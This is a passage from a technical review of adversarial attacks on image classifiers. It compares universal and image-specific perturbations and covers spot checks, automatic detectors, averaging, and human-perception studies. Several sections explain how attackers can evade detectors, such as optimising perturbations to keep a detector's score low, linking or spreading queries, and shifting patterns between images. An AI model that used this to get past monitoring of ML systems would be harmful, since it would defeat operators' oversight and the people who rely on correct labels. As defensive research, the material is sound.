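Finding errors that don't change the label totals requires comparing some predictions with the right answers. If an attack affects a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random checks include at least one affected input is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance takes 299 checks when p is 1% and almost 3,000 when p is 0.1%. In general, it takes about 3/p checks.

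The attack that swapped right and left turns mislabeled 194 of 1,000 signs but left the total for each label unchanged. Checking 14 signs at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one swapped sign. A single check would be enough to find an error under the circular attack.

An operator can find an affected input without recognising the attack, however. The sign classifier gets 2.8% of clean signs wrong, so 300 checks normally turn up eight or nine errors. An attack on 1% of signs adds about three, which is roughly one standard deviation and so within normal variation. The operator would need about 2,600 checks for the increase to reach three standard deviations. Fewer might be enough if the operator also looked at which signs the classifier confuses. Three "turn right" signs labelled "turn left" would stand out if ordinary errors rarely take that form.

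Checks are also more efficient when the operator knows which label matters. In the attack on one of 1,000 classes, an operator checking images at random would need about 3,700 for a 95% chance of including an affected one. But 44% of the images with the sink label are wrong, so if the classifier is otherwise accurate, checking six images with that label would be enough. An operator who worries mainly about false "turn left" labels can check those every day. An operator who doesn't know which label is the sink would have to check six images for each label, or 6,000 in all.

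Rabanser and colleagues suggest another way to choose which images to label. They train a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then compare the original classifier's answers with the true labels on the images that the second classifier most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this gave a good approximation of the accuracy on the new data with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. It also distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones, such as the change of camera angle. Unlike random checks, though, this method depends on the second classifier being able to tell altered images from old ones, which an attacker may be able to prevent.

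The two kinds of monitoring work well together, because counting labels takes almost no effort and checking a few cases can show what caused an alarm. If the pneumonia classifier flags 50 patients instead of one, a radiologist can look again at ten of those X-rays. Most of the ten should show pneumonia if the outbreak is real, but probably none will if an attack caused the increase and the disease is as rare as before.

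The effort needed to check predicted labels depends on who can determine the correct ones. Almost anyone can label 300 traffic signs in less than an hour, but a radiologist who spent three minutes on each of 300 X-rays would need 15 hours, and the clinic would have to repeat the work for every period it wanted to cover. Finding the correct label for a suspicious mole may require a biopsy. For a loan application, it may take years to learn whether the borrower would have repaid, and an attacker may have finished by then.

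Random checks are unlikely to catch an attacker who needs only one error. If somebody alters one X-ray among 10,000, a clinic that checks 300 at random has a 3% chance of picking the altered one, and the label totals change by one.

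## Detectors that inspect inputs: comparing universal and image-specific attacks

An automatic detector can check every input, so it could find the one altered X-ray that random checks would probably miss. Detectors differ mainly in what they measure to score how suspicious an input is.

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to the inner layers of an image classifier. They trained it on clean images and perturbed copies of them to estimate the probability that an image is perturbed. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, built a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It learns what the classifier's internal features normally look like for each class. If an attacker makes the classifier label a cat "dog", Miller and colleagues expect the image's features to be unusual for a dog and too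 typical of a cat, and their score combines the two signs.

An improved version also uses the classifier's confusion matrix on clean inputs. For each possible true class, it divides the score by how often the classifier confuses that class with the predicted one. The invented traffic-sign classifier labels 1 in 100 clean right turns "turn left", so the score for that pair is multiplied by 100. It never labels a clean right turn "stop". Miller and colleagues replace such zeros with a small value, and a value of 1 in 10,000 would multiply the score by 10,000. An implausible mistake therefore counts as evidence of an attack even when the detector sees only one input.

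### Hit rates, false alarms and rare attacks

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On small photographs, Miller and colleagues' improved version had an area of 0.924 against one attack, compared with 0.876 for the version without the confusion matrix. Part of the gain came from allowing for uncertainty about the true class.

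The area under the ROC curve covers all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. Miller and colleagues' best detector had an area of 0.911 against the Carlini and Wagner attack, but its false-alarm rate was 12% when it caught 81% of attacked images. Operators learn more from the detection rate at a false-alarm rate they consider acceptable.

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even if its false-alarm rate is low. In the earlier traffic-sign example, one image in 1,000 is altered, and a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate is right in only about 9% of its flags. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 0.1%. With a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, fewer than 1% of the flags would be right.

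This effect can be hard to see in published figures because test sets usually contain many attacked inputs. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) tests detectors for patches that an attacker puts in view of a robot's camera. One detector flagged every frame that contained a patch of random noise and 1.47% of clean frames, and 98.55% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that about half the frames contained the patch. If only 1 frame in 1,000 contained it, about 6% of the flags would be correct.

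False alarms can be useful when they flag clean images that the classifier got wrong. Miller and colleagues' detector flagged 15.92% of such images at an overall false-alarm rate of 8.45%.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Whether universal or image-specific perturbations are easier to detect depends on whether they are compared at the same size or the same fooling rate. In an invented example, a universal perturbation with a bound of 10 brightness levels fools a classifier on 80% of images, and a detector catches 60% of the perturbed images. Image-specific perturbations with the same bound fool the classifier every time, and the detector catches 75% of them, so they are easier to detect at equal size. But to fool the classifier on just 80% of images, image-specific perturbations might need a bound of only 2 levels, and the detector might then catch 30%, which would make the universal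 attack easier to detect at an equal fooling rate. Comparing at equal size is reasonable if the attacker has a fixed limit on size, and comparing at an equal fooling rate is reasonable if the attacker wants a certain number of errors.

For some comparisons, Metzen and colleagues matched several image-specific attacks by the damage they did, choosing the smallest bound that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%. They measured the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, so guessing would give 50%. The more damaging attacks were generally easier to detect. On small photographs, the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for those that reduced it below 10%.

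Other experiments fix the maximum perturbation size instead. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* limits all its universal attacks to perturbations of at most 10 levels. This is a fair way to compare their fooling rates, but it doesn't show how small each perturbation could be for a given rate.

Changing the bound can also change which detector looks best. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests several scores on 14 networks that classify small photographs, using an image-specific attack. One score measures whether the prediction stays stable when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or changed in four other mild ways. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for this score and three others.

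| What the score measures | Bound of 2 levels | Bound of 4 levels | Bound of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the predicted label | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Instability of the prediction under mild changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Distance of the internal features from those of clean images | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of the internal features under mild changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

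Instability is a better sign of an attack than feature distance at a bound of 2, but a worse one at 8. Using low confidence to detect attacks does worse than guessing at every bound because the attack makes the classifier assign high confidence to the wrong label. At a bound of 8, an attacked image has higher confidence than a clean one in about 98% of pairs, so a detector that flagged high confidence would have an area under the ROC curve of 0.977 against this attack. However, it would also flag the clean images that the classifier labels with the most confidence.

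Detection also depends on how many inputs the detector sees before it decides. *USAD* (2026) tests whether a set of images looks adversarial. It reports perfect detection of five attacks with sets of 50 adversarial images and a perturbation bound of 4 levels. An earlier statistical test often detected fewer than 40% of such sets when the attack was computed on a different network. These results don't show how well either test would work on a single image, and neither test would help against an attacker who alters just one.

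### Whether a universal perturbation has to be larger

Miller and colleagues did not test universal perturbations, but they predicted that their detector should be "highly successful" against them. They argued that a perturbation that works on nearly every image has to be larger than one made for a single image, and so should be easier to detect.

The first step is right if the image-specific attacker always uses the smallest perturbation that works. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label of image x. A universal perturbation v can change that label only if its size is at least r(x). If v fools the classifier on 80% of images, its size must be at least r(x) for each of those images, and so at least the 80th percentile of r(x). The image-specific attacker needs a perturbation of size only r(x), which is smaller for most images.

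However, many image-specific attacks don't look for the smallest perturbation. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks Miller and colleagues tested, takes a step of a fixed size. Park and colleagues gave universal and image-specific perturbations the same norm bound, so size is no reason to expect a difference in detection in a comparison like theirs.

The second step holds for some attacks and detectors. As Miller and colleagues made the Carlini and Wagner attack stronger, it tended to succeed more often and become easier to detect. At the weakest setting, the ROC area was 0.711, but the attack succeeded only 31% of the time. With the fast gradient sign method on small photographs, detection showed no clear trend as they increased the step size, and they suggest that step size may only weakly control this attack's strength. In the table above, the instability score gets worse as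 the bound rises, so larger perturbations aren't easier for every detector to catch.

An attack's size also depends on how it is measured. One attack on handwritten digits turns a small share of the pixels completely white, so it is small by the number of pixels changed but large by the greatest change to any pixel. Miller and colleagues detected it with an ROC area of 0.97 just by counting the separate white regions in each image, since a clean digit usually has one.

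Miller and colleagues' detector might respond differently to universal and image-specific perturbations of equal size. It relies partly on the image's features still being typical of the true class and atypical of the predicted one. Zhang and colleagues found that a network's output for an image with a universal perturbation mostly follows the perturbation. If the internal features follow it too, both signs of an attack may weaken. The detector's use of the confusion matrix, however, would make universal attacks easier to detect, because a dominant label causes many mistakes that the classifier normally almost never makes. An image-specific attacker could choose a common confusion instead. Miller and colleagues chose the wrong label at random for each image, so their results don't show how much choosing a common confusion would help.

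### Regular patterns in both kinds of perturbation

Metzen and colleagues' detector succeeded on image-specific attacks, which suggests that the attacks they tested perturb images in ways regular enough for a detector to learn. They noted that image-specific attacks could in principle choose irregularly among many different perturbations, which would make them hard to detect, whereas a universal perturbation is the same every time.

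The regularity differs from attack to attack. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method was right 89% of the time on that attack but only 61% of the time on a version of DeepFool. A detector trained on that version of DeepFool was right 84% of the time on the fast gradient sign method. One detector, which Metzen and colleagues trained on small perturbations from an iterative attack, did no better than chance. A detector trained on larger perturbations from the same attack was right 78% of the time on the small ones, so the small perturbations were detectable, but the detector trained on them had failed to learn the pattern.

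Park and colleagues also found that image-specific perturbations have learnable patterns. They perturbed each training image towards a randomly chosen class and relabelled it as that class, so that only the perturbation gave information about the label. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on clean images with the correct labels. The network trained with image-specific perturbations was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for universal perturbations and 10% for guessing. Image-specific perturbations therefore contained more information useful for classifying new images. Detecting tampering is a different task, but the result is evidence that these perturbations are not just irregular noise.

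Universal perturbations depended less on their position in the image than image-specific ones did. When Park and colleagues shifted image-specific perturbations by more than eight pixels relative to their images, the success rate fell to 10%, the level of chance. Universal perturbations still worked to some extent after much larger shifts. The parts of the universal perturbations that most affected the network were also the easiest for people to recognise as the target class. A detector could in principle look for such a pattern anywhere in an image, but Park and colleagues didn't test one.

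### What averaging reveals

If an attacker adds the same perturbation to many different images, an operator may be able to recover the perturbation by averaging the images, because their content tends to cancel out while the perturbation remains.

Suppose the brightness of a pixel varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 60 levels, and the perturbation raises it by 10. Over n independent images, the average brightness has a standard error of 60/√n, so the ratio of the perturbation to the remaining variation is

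10 / (60/√n) = √n / 6.

The ratio is 1/6 for a single image, 1 for 36 images and 5 for 900. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If the images are clean, the chance that at least one of these values has an average that is off by five or more standard errors is at most about 9%. If the perturbation changes every value by 10 levels, about half of the averages will be off by that much after 900 images.

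Image-specific perturbations leave no such fixed trace. If each one is as likely to lower the pixel by 10 levels as to raise it by 10, the perturbations average out at the same rate as the variation between images. After 900 images, the average perturbation is typically about a third of a level, while the standard error is 2 levels. The ratio is 1/6, the same as for a single image, and collecting more images won't improve it.

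This calculation assumes that the operator knows the average of clean images exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from another 900 images, the ratio for the universal perturbation falls from 5 to about 3.5. The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. If 900 video frames come in groups of 20 nearly identical frames, the ratio is only about 1.1. A dirty lens or a change in lighting can also shift the average, so the operator still has to work out what caused the shift.

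Averaging also depends on the attacker adding the same perturbation in the same place every time. Universal perturbations can still work after a shift, so an attacker could move them from one image to the next. Metzen and colleagues also point to a finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that one network can have many universal perturbations with little in common, so an attacker wouldn't have to rely on one.

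A detector may still find signs of the attack method in image-specific perturbations. In *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022) compared the colours in perturbations from three attack methods. Perturbations from the same method resembled one another more than those from different methods, even when they targeted different classifiers. Their detector estimates the perturbation in a single image, and a second network then predicts whether an attack produced it. Another version also identifies the attack method. These signs are less specific than the fixed pattern of a universal attack, but a detector may need only one altered image to find them.

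### Tests of recent detectors

Recent papers rarely test both kinds of perturbation on the same detector. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) compares them under the same constraints, with every perturbation confined to a band of the image. The target is a classifier that distinguishes AI-generated images from real ones. One universal perturbation made it accept about 35% of the generated images as real, and image-specific perturbations succeeded more often. The paper reports an ROC area of 0.923 under the universal attack, but this measures how well the classifier still recognises generated images, not how detectable the perturbation is.

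The title of *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) can also mislead, because "universal" describes a detector that should work on many attacks. The paper tests the detector on eight attacks, most of them image-specific variants of the fast gradient sign method. After training on that method alone, the detector averaged 99.80% accuracy on other attacks that use gradients. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was only 84.39% on one attack that the paper links to physical perturbations.

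*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also trains a detector on one image-specific attack and tests it on four others. The detector still separates clean images from attacked ones well. According to the paper, this suggests that it doesn't depend only on features specific to the training attack.

The patches in *Detect and Suppress* are closer to universal perturbations because the same patch appears in many frames. Two detectors, each trained for a different patch, caught their own patches every time, with false-alarm rates of 1.47% and 9.45%. The first detector flagged only 5.74% of frames with a plain white patch and 2.17% of those with a black one, so it wasn't reacting to just any object in the picture. But it flagged every frame with a random-noise patch, so an alarm didn't necessarily mean that someone had designed the patch to mislead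 the robot. The second detector flagged 16% to 23% of frames with white, black or noise patches.

These results show that detectors can recognise both kinds of attack well when the attacks resemble the training examples. They don't show which kind is easier to detect, because the detectors, images and test conditions all differ. A direct test would use the same detector and classifier for both kinds of perturbation, once at equal size and once at an equal fooling rate. It would report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, for single images and for larger sets. Without such a test, averaging is the best reason to think that universal attacks are easier to detect in a long stream of inputs, and there is no comparably strong reason to think so for a single image.

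### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors that work well against fixed attacks often fail against an attacker who knows how they work, because the attacker can look for a perturbation that fools the classifier and also keeps the detector's suspicion score low. Metzen and colleagues tested this with an attack that balanced the two aims. At some settings, the original detector performed close to chance while the classifier's accuracy was below 30%. A new detector trained against such attackers was right more than 70% of the time at every setting.

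Evading a detector can make an attack less effective. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests an attacker who tries to keep the wrong prediction stable under the six mild changes. The weight in the table is how much the attacker prioritizes stability, and all results are for a bound of 8 levels.

| Weight on stability | Share of attacks that succeed | ROC area of the instability score |
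|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At the highest weight, attacked images look more stable than clean ones, but few of them fool the classifier. The paper concludes that this attacker can rarely achieve both aims. The middle row is more worrying for a defender, because the attacker still succeeds 86% of the time and a detector with an area of 0.67 would miss most attacks at any false-alarm rate an operator could tolerate.

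Miller and colleagues' detector held up better against an informed attacker. An attacker who had full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector fooled the classifier and avoided detection in at most about 25% of attempts, at a false-alarm rate of 14%. The figure was 19% for an attacker who didn't know the detector, at a false-alarm rate of 12%. But the informed attacker changed the image one pixel at a time, and a better search might succeed more often.

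All three experiments used image-specific perturbations. A single universal perturbation would have to both fool the classifier and avoid the detector on most images. That should be harder than finding a separate perturbation for each image, for the same reason that a universal perturbation has to be larger than the smallest image-specific one. How much harder is still unknown and would depend on the detector.

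### Queries that an operator can see

Attackers who can only query a model may have to submit many versions of an image and watch how the answers change. Most of the attacks Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. At 500 queries per image, an attacker using an image-specific attack would need 10,000 queries to cause 20 errors. An attacker who already has a universal perturbation can add it to new images without further queries.

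Those queries may be easier to notice than the final image. Suppose a detector flags 20% of the trial images and 1% of clean ones. It would flag about 100 of the attacker's 500 queries, but only about 5 of 500 from an ordinary user. The operator can see this difference only if the attacker's queries come from one account or are similar enough to link.

Attackers can avoid these queries if a perturbation made for another network transfers. Park and colleagues found that image-specific perturbations transferred better than universal ones of the same size, both to another network of the same design and to one of a different design. An image-specific attack therefore doesn't always need more queries than a universal one.

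An attacker might also use queries to build a copy of a hidden classifier. Miller and colleagues note that an earlier method did this with random inputs and might need 10,000 queries or more. They argue that each query would be highly suspicious because random inputs look nothing like real images, even if the attacker spread the queries over many automated accounts. They didn't test this claim, and they expect queries based on real images to be harder to detect.

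## What people notice: studies with human participants

An automatic detector gives the same image the same score every time, but a person's answer depends on the image and on what the researcher asks, how long the person can look, and whether they expect to find something wrong. Two experiments from 2025 show how much the results can vary.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to decide whether each of a set of bird photographs contained a perturbation. The perturbations had norm bounds of 1, 2, 4 or 8 out of 255 brightness levels. People almost always missed the perturbations at 1 level and did poorly at 2, but they caught most of them at 4 and over 80% at 8.

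Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their universal perturbations "quasi-imperceptible", but their bound of 10 levels is larger than any size in this survey. The 80% may not carry over, because the survey used image-specific perturbations and universal ones look different. The survey result is still a reason to doubt that people who know what to look for would miss a 10-level perturbation.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested an attack that changes only a square patch covering 14% of the image. It places the patch where the texture is busy and avoids changing the base colour of the pixels. They showed 20 pairs of images to 28 people, each pair containing a clean image and an attacked version of it. Ten pairs used this attack, and ten used a simpler one that could change each value in the patch by up to 16 levels. The participants picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of judgements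 for the first attack (about 12 of 280) and 94.5% for the simpler one (about 265 of 280).

### Sensitivity and caution

Each participant in the bird survey saw ten birds, each in one clean and four perturbed versions. A participant who answered "perturbed" for all 50 images would have been right 80% of the time.

Psychologists therefore separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily that person says yes. Their usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

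d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The idea is that every image gives the viewer some impression of strangeness, which varies from image to image along a bell curve. The curve for altered images lies d′ standard deviations above the curve for clean ones, and the viewer says "altered" when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Moving the threshold changes both H and F but not d′.

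The table shows what a hit rate of 80% can mean. Accuracy is for equal numbers of clean and altered images.

| False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.5% | 2.49 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.68 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 50% | 0 |

In the last row, the viewer flags four out of five images of either kind and can't tell the two kinds apart. Redgrave and Czajka also recorded how often people flagged the clean birds, which readers need to know before taking 80% as a measure of what people can see.

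Accuracy can also understate how well a cautious viewer detects altered images. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 1. One has a neutral threshold, catches 69% of altered images and flags 31% of clean ones. The other has to stop a production line with every alarm, so they flag only 2% of clean images and catch about 15% of altered ones. The second person's accuracy is 56%, compared with 69% for the first, although both are equally able to tell altered images from clean ones.

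The patch study has a similar problem. Participants could answer that the left image was adversarial, that the right one was, that both were adversarial or that both were clean, so anyone who was unsure could choose "both clean". The 4.2% therefore shows that people rarely felt confident enough to pick out the adversarial image. If they had been forced to choose one of the two, they might still have done better than the 50% expected from guessing. Dutta and Zhang also describe no pairs of two clean images, so their study gives no false-alarm rate.

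### Recognising the object

In some studies, participants only have to say what a picture shows. Papernot and others gave 349 people this task with handwritten digits. It tests whether an attack has left the content intact, but not whether people notice the attack, since a person can read a 7 correctly and still see that someone has altered it.

People can also misread an attacked image. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which certain perturbations made people's decisions worse when they had little time. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that the perturbations in that experiment could change each pixel value by 32 levels and that people had three classes to choose from. It adds that a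 change well under half that size, in the ℓ2 norm, is enough to paste a different object into the picture. Fooling people with such an attack is uninteresting, because the picture now shows something else.

When a user checks labels against images, whether they can still recognize what the image originally showed matters more than whether they notice the perturbation. If a perturbation makes a right-turn sign look like a left-turn sign to both the driver and the classifier, the driver has no reason to object to the wrong label.

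### Judging one image at a time

In practice, an observer usually sees only the altered image, not the original. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) imitated this in *Adversarial Camouflage* by showing 130 people single images from three attacks and asking whether each was "natural and realistic". The first attack put a conspicuous round patch on the object, and participants called 19.0% of its images natural. The second added an ordinary perturbation of up to 16 levels to the object, and 77.3% were called natural. The third, the researchers' own, made a large change but gave it the colours and texture of another photograph of the same kind of object, and 80.7% were called natural.

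The patch clearly stood out. The other two attacks differ by only about 1.6 standard errors, so the study doesn't show which of them looks more natural. It also included no clean images, and people sometimes doubt real photographs, so it's unclear how well the camouflage worked. It was nearly perfect if participants would have called 85% of clean images natural, but it failed on almost one image in five if they would have called 99% natural.

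Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues made that comparison in *SCOOTER* (2025). They collected ratings from 346 people for six "unrestricted" attacks, which don't limit how much any pixel can change but are meant to look natural. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 images produced by one of the attacks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The first three attacks in the table use image generators, and the other three change colours.

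| Attack | Share of attempts that fooled the classifier | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

A study with too few participants can find no significant difference between real and attacked images even when they look different. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. The test assumes that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points, and counts an attack as imperceptible only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption in both directions. They chose the margin by simulating how much the average rating of real images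 varies between groups of participants. None of the six attacks passed, and the smallest difference was more than five times the margin.

The attack that fooled the classifier most often was also the easiest for people to see, and the least visible one rarely worked. But the six attacks did not show a consistent trade-off between success and visibility. SemanticAdv, an old and simple attack that shifts the colours of the whole image, was less visible than DiffAttack and also less successful, while ACA did better than SemanticAdv on both success and the rating gap. The classifier had been trained to resist small perturbations, which may have forced the attacks to make larger changes than they would need against a classifier without that training.

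People rated real photographs lower when they saw them among images from AdvPP or ACA, the two attacks with the smallest gaps. Those participants also took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 for the others. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that subtle alterations made people examine every picture more closely and become less sure about the real ones. Each experiment had different participants, so differences between the groups could account for some of the effect. If this explanation is right, a subtle attack not only produces images that are harder to spot but also makes people suspect clean ones.

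### Comparing an image with its original

Göpfert and colleagues showed 35 people 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and asked whether the two images were identical. The images were identical in a third of the pairs. In another third, one image had been altered by an ordinary attack, which kept changing the picture until the classifier was 99% certain of the wrong label. This can leave visible patterns in smooth areas. In the rest, the attack changed only areas with a lot of detail, where changes are harder to see.

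Participants almost always recognised identical pairs as identical. They called pairs from the second attack identical much more often than pairs from the first. Limiting an attack to part of the image usually means changing those pixels more, so the second attack may well have made larger changes even though participants noticed it less.

In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave more than 20 people up to 100 seconds per image and let them zoom in freely. Participants said whether a clean image, always on the left, matched the images to its right, which were either clean copies or came from one of four attacks. For Liu and colleagues' own attack, which slightly moves pixels within the main object instead of adding values to them, 89% of the answers were "the same". For the three attacks they compared it with, people spotted a difference in more than 90%, 55% and 30% of cases. The remaining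 11% for their own attack is hard to interpret without knowing how often people saw a difference in the clean copies.

Guo and colleagues tested much smaller changes. Their 50 participants saw two images for a tenth of a second each, with a tenth of a second between them, and said whether they were completely identical. Each altered image and its original were paired in four ways: altered then original, original then altered, altered twice, and original twice. Half the pairs were therefore identical, so someone who always gave the same answer would score 50%. With the smallest changes, participants scored 51%. If they were equally accurate on identical and different pairs, the difference between z(H) and z(F) would be only 0.05.

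That size was an ℓ2 norm of 1, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73. If the attack spread the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value would move by about two-thirds of a brightness level. To check that people were paying attention, Guo and colleagues included pairs of two different photographs, and participants got 97.4% of them right. The perturbations were designed to change the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, not the labels of a classifier, so the result is about very small changes in general.

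Showing people the original and altered images side by side is a strict test of whether an attack is noticeable. If they can't find the change this way, even with plenty of time, they are unlikely to find it in the altered image alone. But a change they spot side by side may go unnoticed in practice. A slightly duller sky, for example, looks ordinary unless the original is next to it.

### Warnings, viewing time and expertise

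Three of these studies used ordinary perturbations of a similar size and got very different results. Redgrave and Czajka's participants flagged over 80% of single images at 8 levels. Duan and colleagues' participants called only about 23% unnatural, even though the perturbations were twice as large, at 16 levels. Dutta and Zhang's participants, also at 16 levels, identified 94.5% of images shown in pairs. The studies used different photographs and perturbed different parts of them, so not all of the variation comes from the questions they asked.

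The instructions are a likely reason. Before the bird survey, participants saw a clean image beside one perturbed by 8 levels, then another clean image beside one perturbed by 1 level, so they knew what to look for. Duan and colleagues' participants judged only whether an image looked natural and realistic. Someone could notice fine grain in a photograph, attribute it to a cheap camera and still call the image natural.

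*How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard procedure to deal with differences like these, and SCOOTER was built on it. Participants first take a colour-blindness test, because many unrestricted attacks change colours and colour-blind participants would make them seem less visible than they are. They then read a short explanation of common alterations, such as filters and recoloured areas, and have to find the altered image in at least five of six pairs. The original plan was to use a slider from −100 to +100 and recruit 690 people per attack. The SCOOTER study used the five-point scale instead and found that 50 people per attack were enough.

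Of the 128 people who accepted the invitation to the first of the six SCOOTER experiments, 74 were left after screening and dropouts. All 128 had said they weren't colour-blind, but 17 failed the colour test. Another 16 failed the practice pairs, and 5 failed attention checks during the main task. Carelessness may explain many of the failures on the colour test, since people often missed the option for saying that they saw no digit.

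This makes the ratings more reliable, but it also means they come from alert people who have had some practice and know they are looking for alterations. Half of the photographs they rated had been attacked, whereas someone who reviews camera images at work may never have seen an attack. These are good conditions for testing whether an attack is invisible. To find out whether people would notice it during ordinary work, a researcher would have to give them another task and ask about the images only afterwards.

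The effect of viewing time is harder to isolate, because the studies with the shortest and longest viewing times used different attacks. Guo and colleagues' participants could tell two photographs apart in a tenth of a second, but they couldn't see a tiny perturbation in that time. The smallest perturbations in the bird survey also went almost entirely unnoticed, even though they could be slightly larger in the ℓ2 norm. The 51% is therefore probably due more to the size of the change than to the short viewing time.

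There is little evidence on whether expertise helps people notice attacks. All 28 participants in the patch study had a background in machine learning and 82% knew about adversarial examples, yet they almost never picked out the less visible patches. The study had no comparison group without that background, so it can't show whether knowledge helped with the other patches. Redgrave and Czajka recruited members of the public online, so people don't seem to need special training beyond a couple of examples to notice an 8-level perturbation.

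Familiarity with a website may even make fake versions harder to recognise. Yuan and colleagues found that participants who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at recognising phishing pages that imitated it, and suggest overconfidence as the reason.

### Seeing the same perturbation again

These experiments mostly used perturbations computed for particular images, and they measured how often people noticed each one. A universal attack applies the same perturbation to many images, so an observer may see it hundreds of times.

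Suppose a viewer flags 10% of images with a certain faint perturbation and 5% of clean ones, which gives a d′ of 0.36. The viewer will probably miss a single altered image, but if the attacker perturbs every image in a long series, each one provides a little more evidence. For n independent images, the d′ for the series can be as high as √n times the d′ for one image. For 68 images, that maximum is about 3, which would let the viewer recognise 91% of attacked series while raising false alarms on 5% of clean ones.

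This is an upper limit, because few people could combine 68 faint impressions perfectly. But the calculation leaves out learning. Göpfert and colleagues remark that after seeing several adversarial images, a person can quickly learn to recognize typical patterns, which depend on the network under attack. A universal perturbation should be easier to learn, because the pattern is always the same. Dutta and Zhang also thought that their participants became more suspicious as they went through the pairs, which would explain why a few of them called both images adversarial.

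People might also get used to a constant pattern. If every image from a camera has the same faint texture from the day the camera goes into service, the operator may take the texture for a property of the lens. An experiment could test this by showing one group the same perturbation on every image and another group a different perturbation on each image, with the same norm bound for both groups.

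### Whether distortion measures predict what people notice

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers report a computed measure of distortion instead. Liu and colleagues reported both, so readers can compare them. In the table, lower numbers mean less distortion.

| Attack | Images that people spotted | LPIPS | Mean squared error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | over 90% | 0.160 | 95.7 | 60.2 |
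| AdvDrop | over 55% | 0.096 | 17.0 | 46.8 |
| Chroma-Shift | over 30% | 0.014 | 23.5 | 88.9 |
| SSTA | 11% | 0.004 | 2.1 | 16.4 |

LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to the two images, and it ranks the four attacks in the same order as the participants did. Mean squared error, which compares the images pixel by pixel, reverses the middle two attacks. FID compares the overall statistics of two collections of images, and it rates Chroma-Shift as the worst of the four, although participants noticed it second least often. Four attacks are too few to establish that LPIPS is reliable, but they do show that the choice of measure can change which attack looks stealthier.

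SCOOTER's results are less encouraging for automatic measures. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight of them into one score, which ranked Natural Color Fool clearly best, though people found it the easiest attack to spot. AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest rating gaps, ranked last. The measure TOPIQ, which scores each image separately, came closer to the human ranking, but its correlation with people's ratings of individual images rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for three of the attacks.

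Fazlija and colleagues also gave the rating task to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. It recognised most images from four of the attacks as altered, but on average it rated AdvPP images as more likely real than not (+0.50, compared with −0.52 from people). A study with people cost about £215 per attack and the model at most about $5, so they suggest using the model for a rough first check.

The evidence outside photography is similar. Vadillo and Santana had people listen to speech with universal perturbations and concluded that the usual distortion measures do not reliably predict what listeners hear. In the phishing study by Yuan and colleagues, participants noticed added typing errors more than visually larger changes such as a new background. A typing error changes very few pixels, but people know how the word should look.

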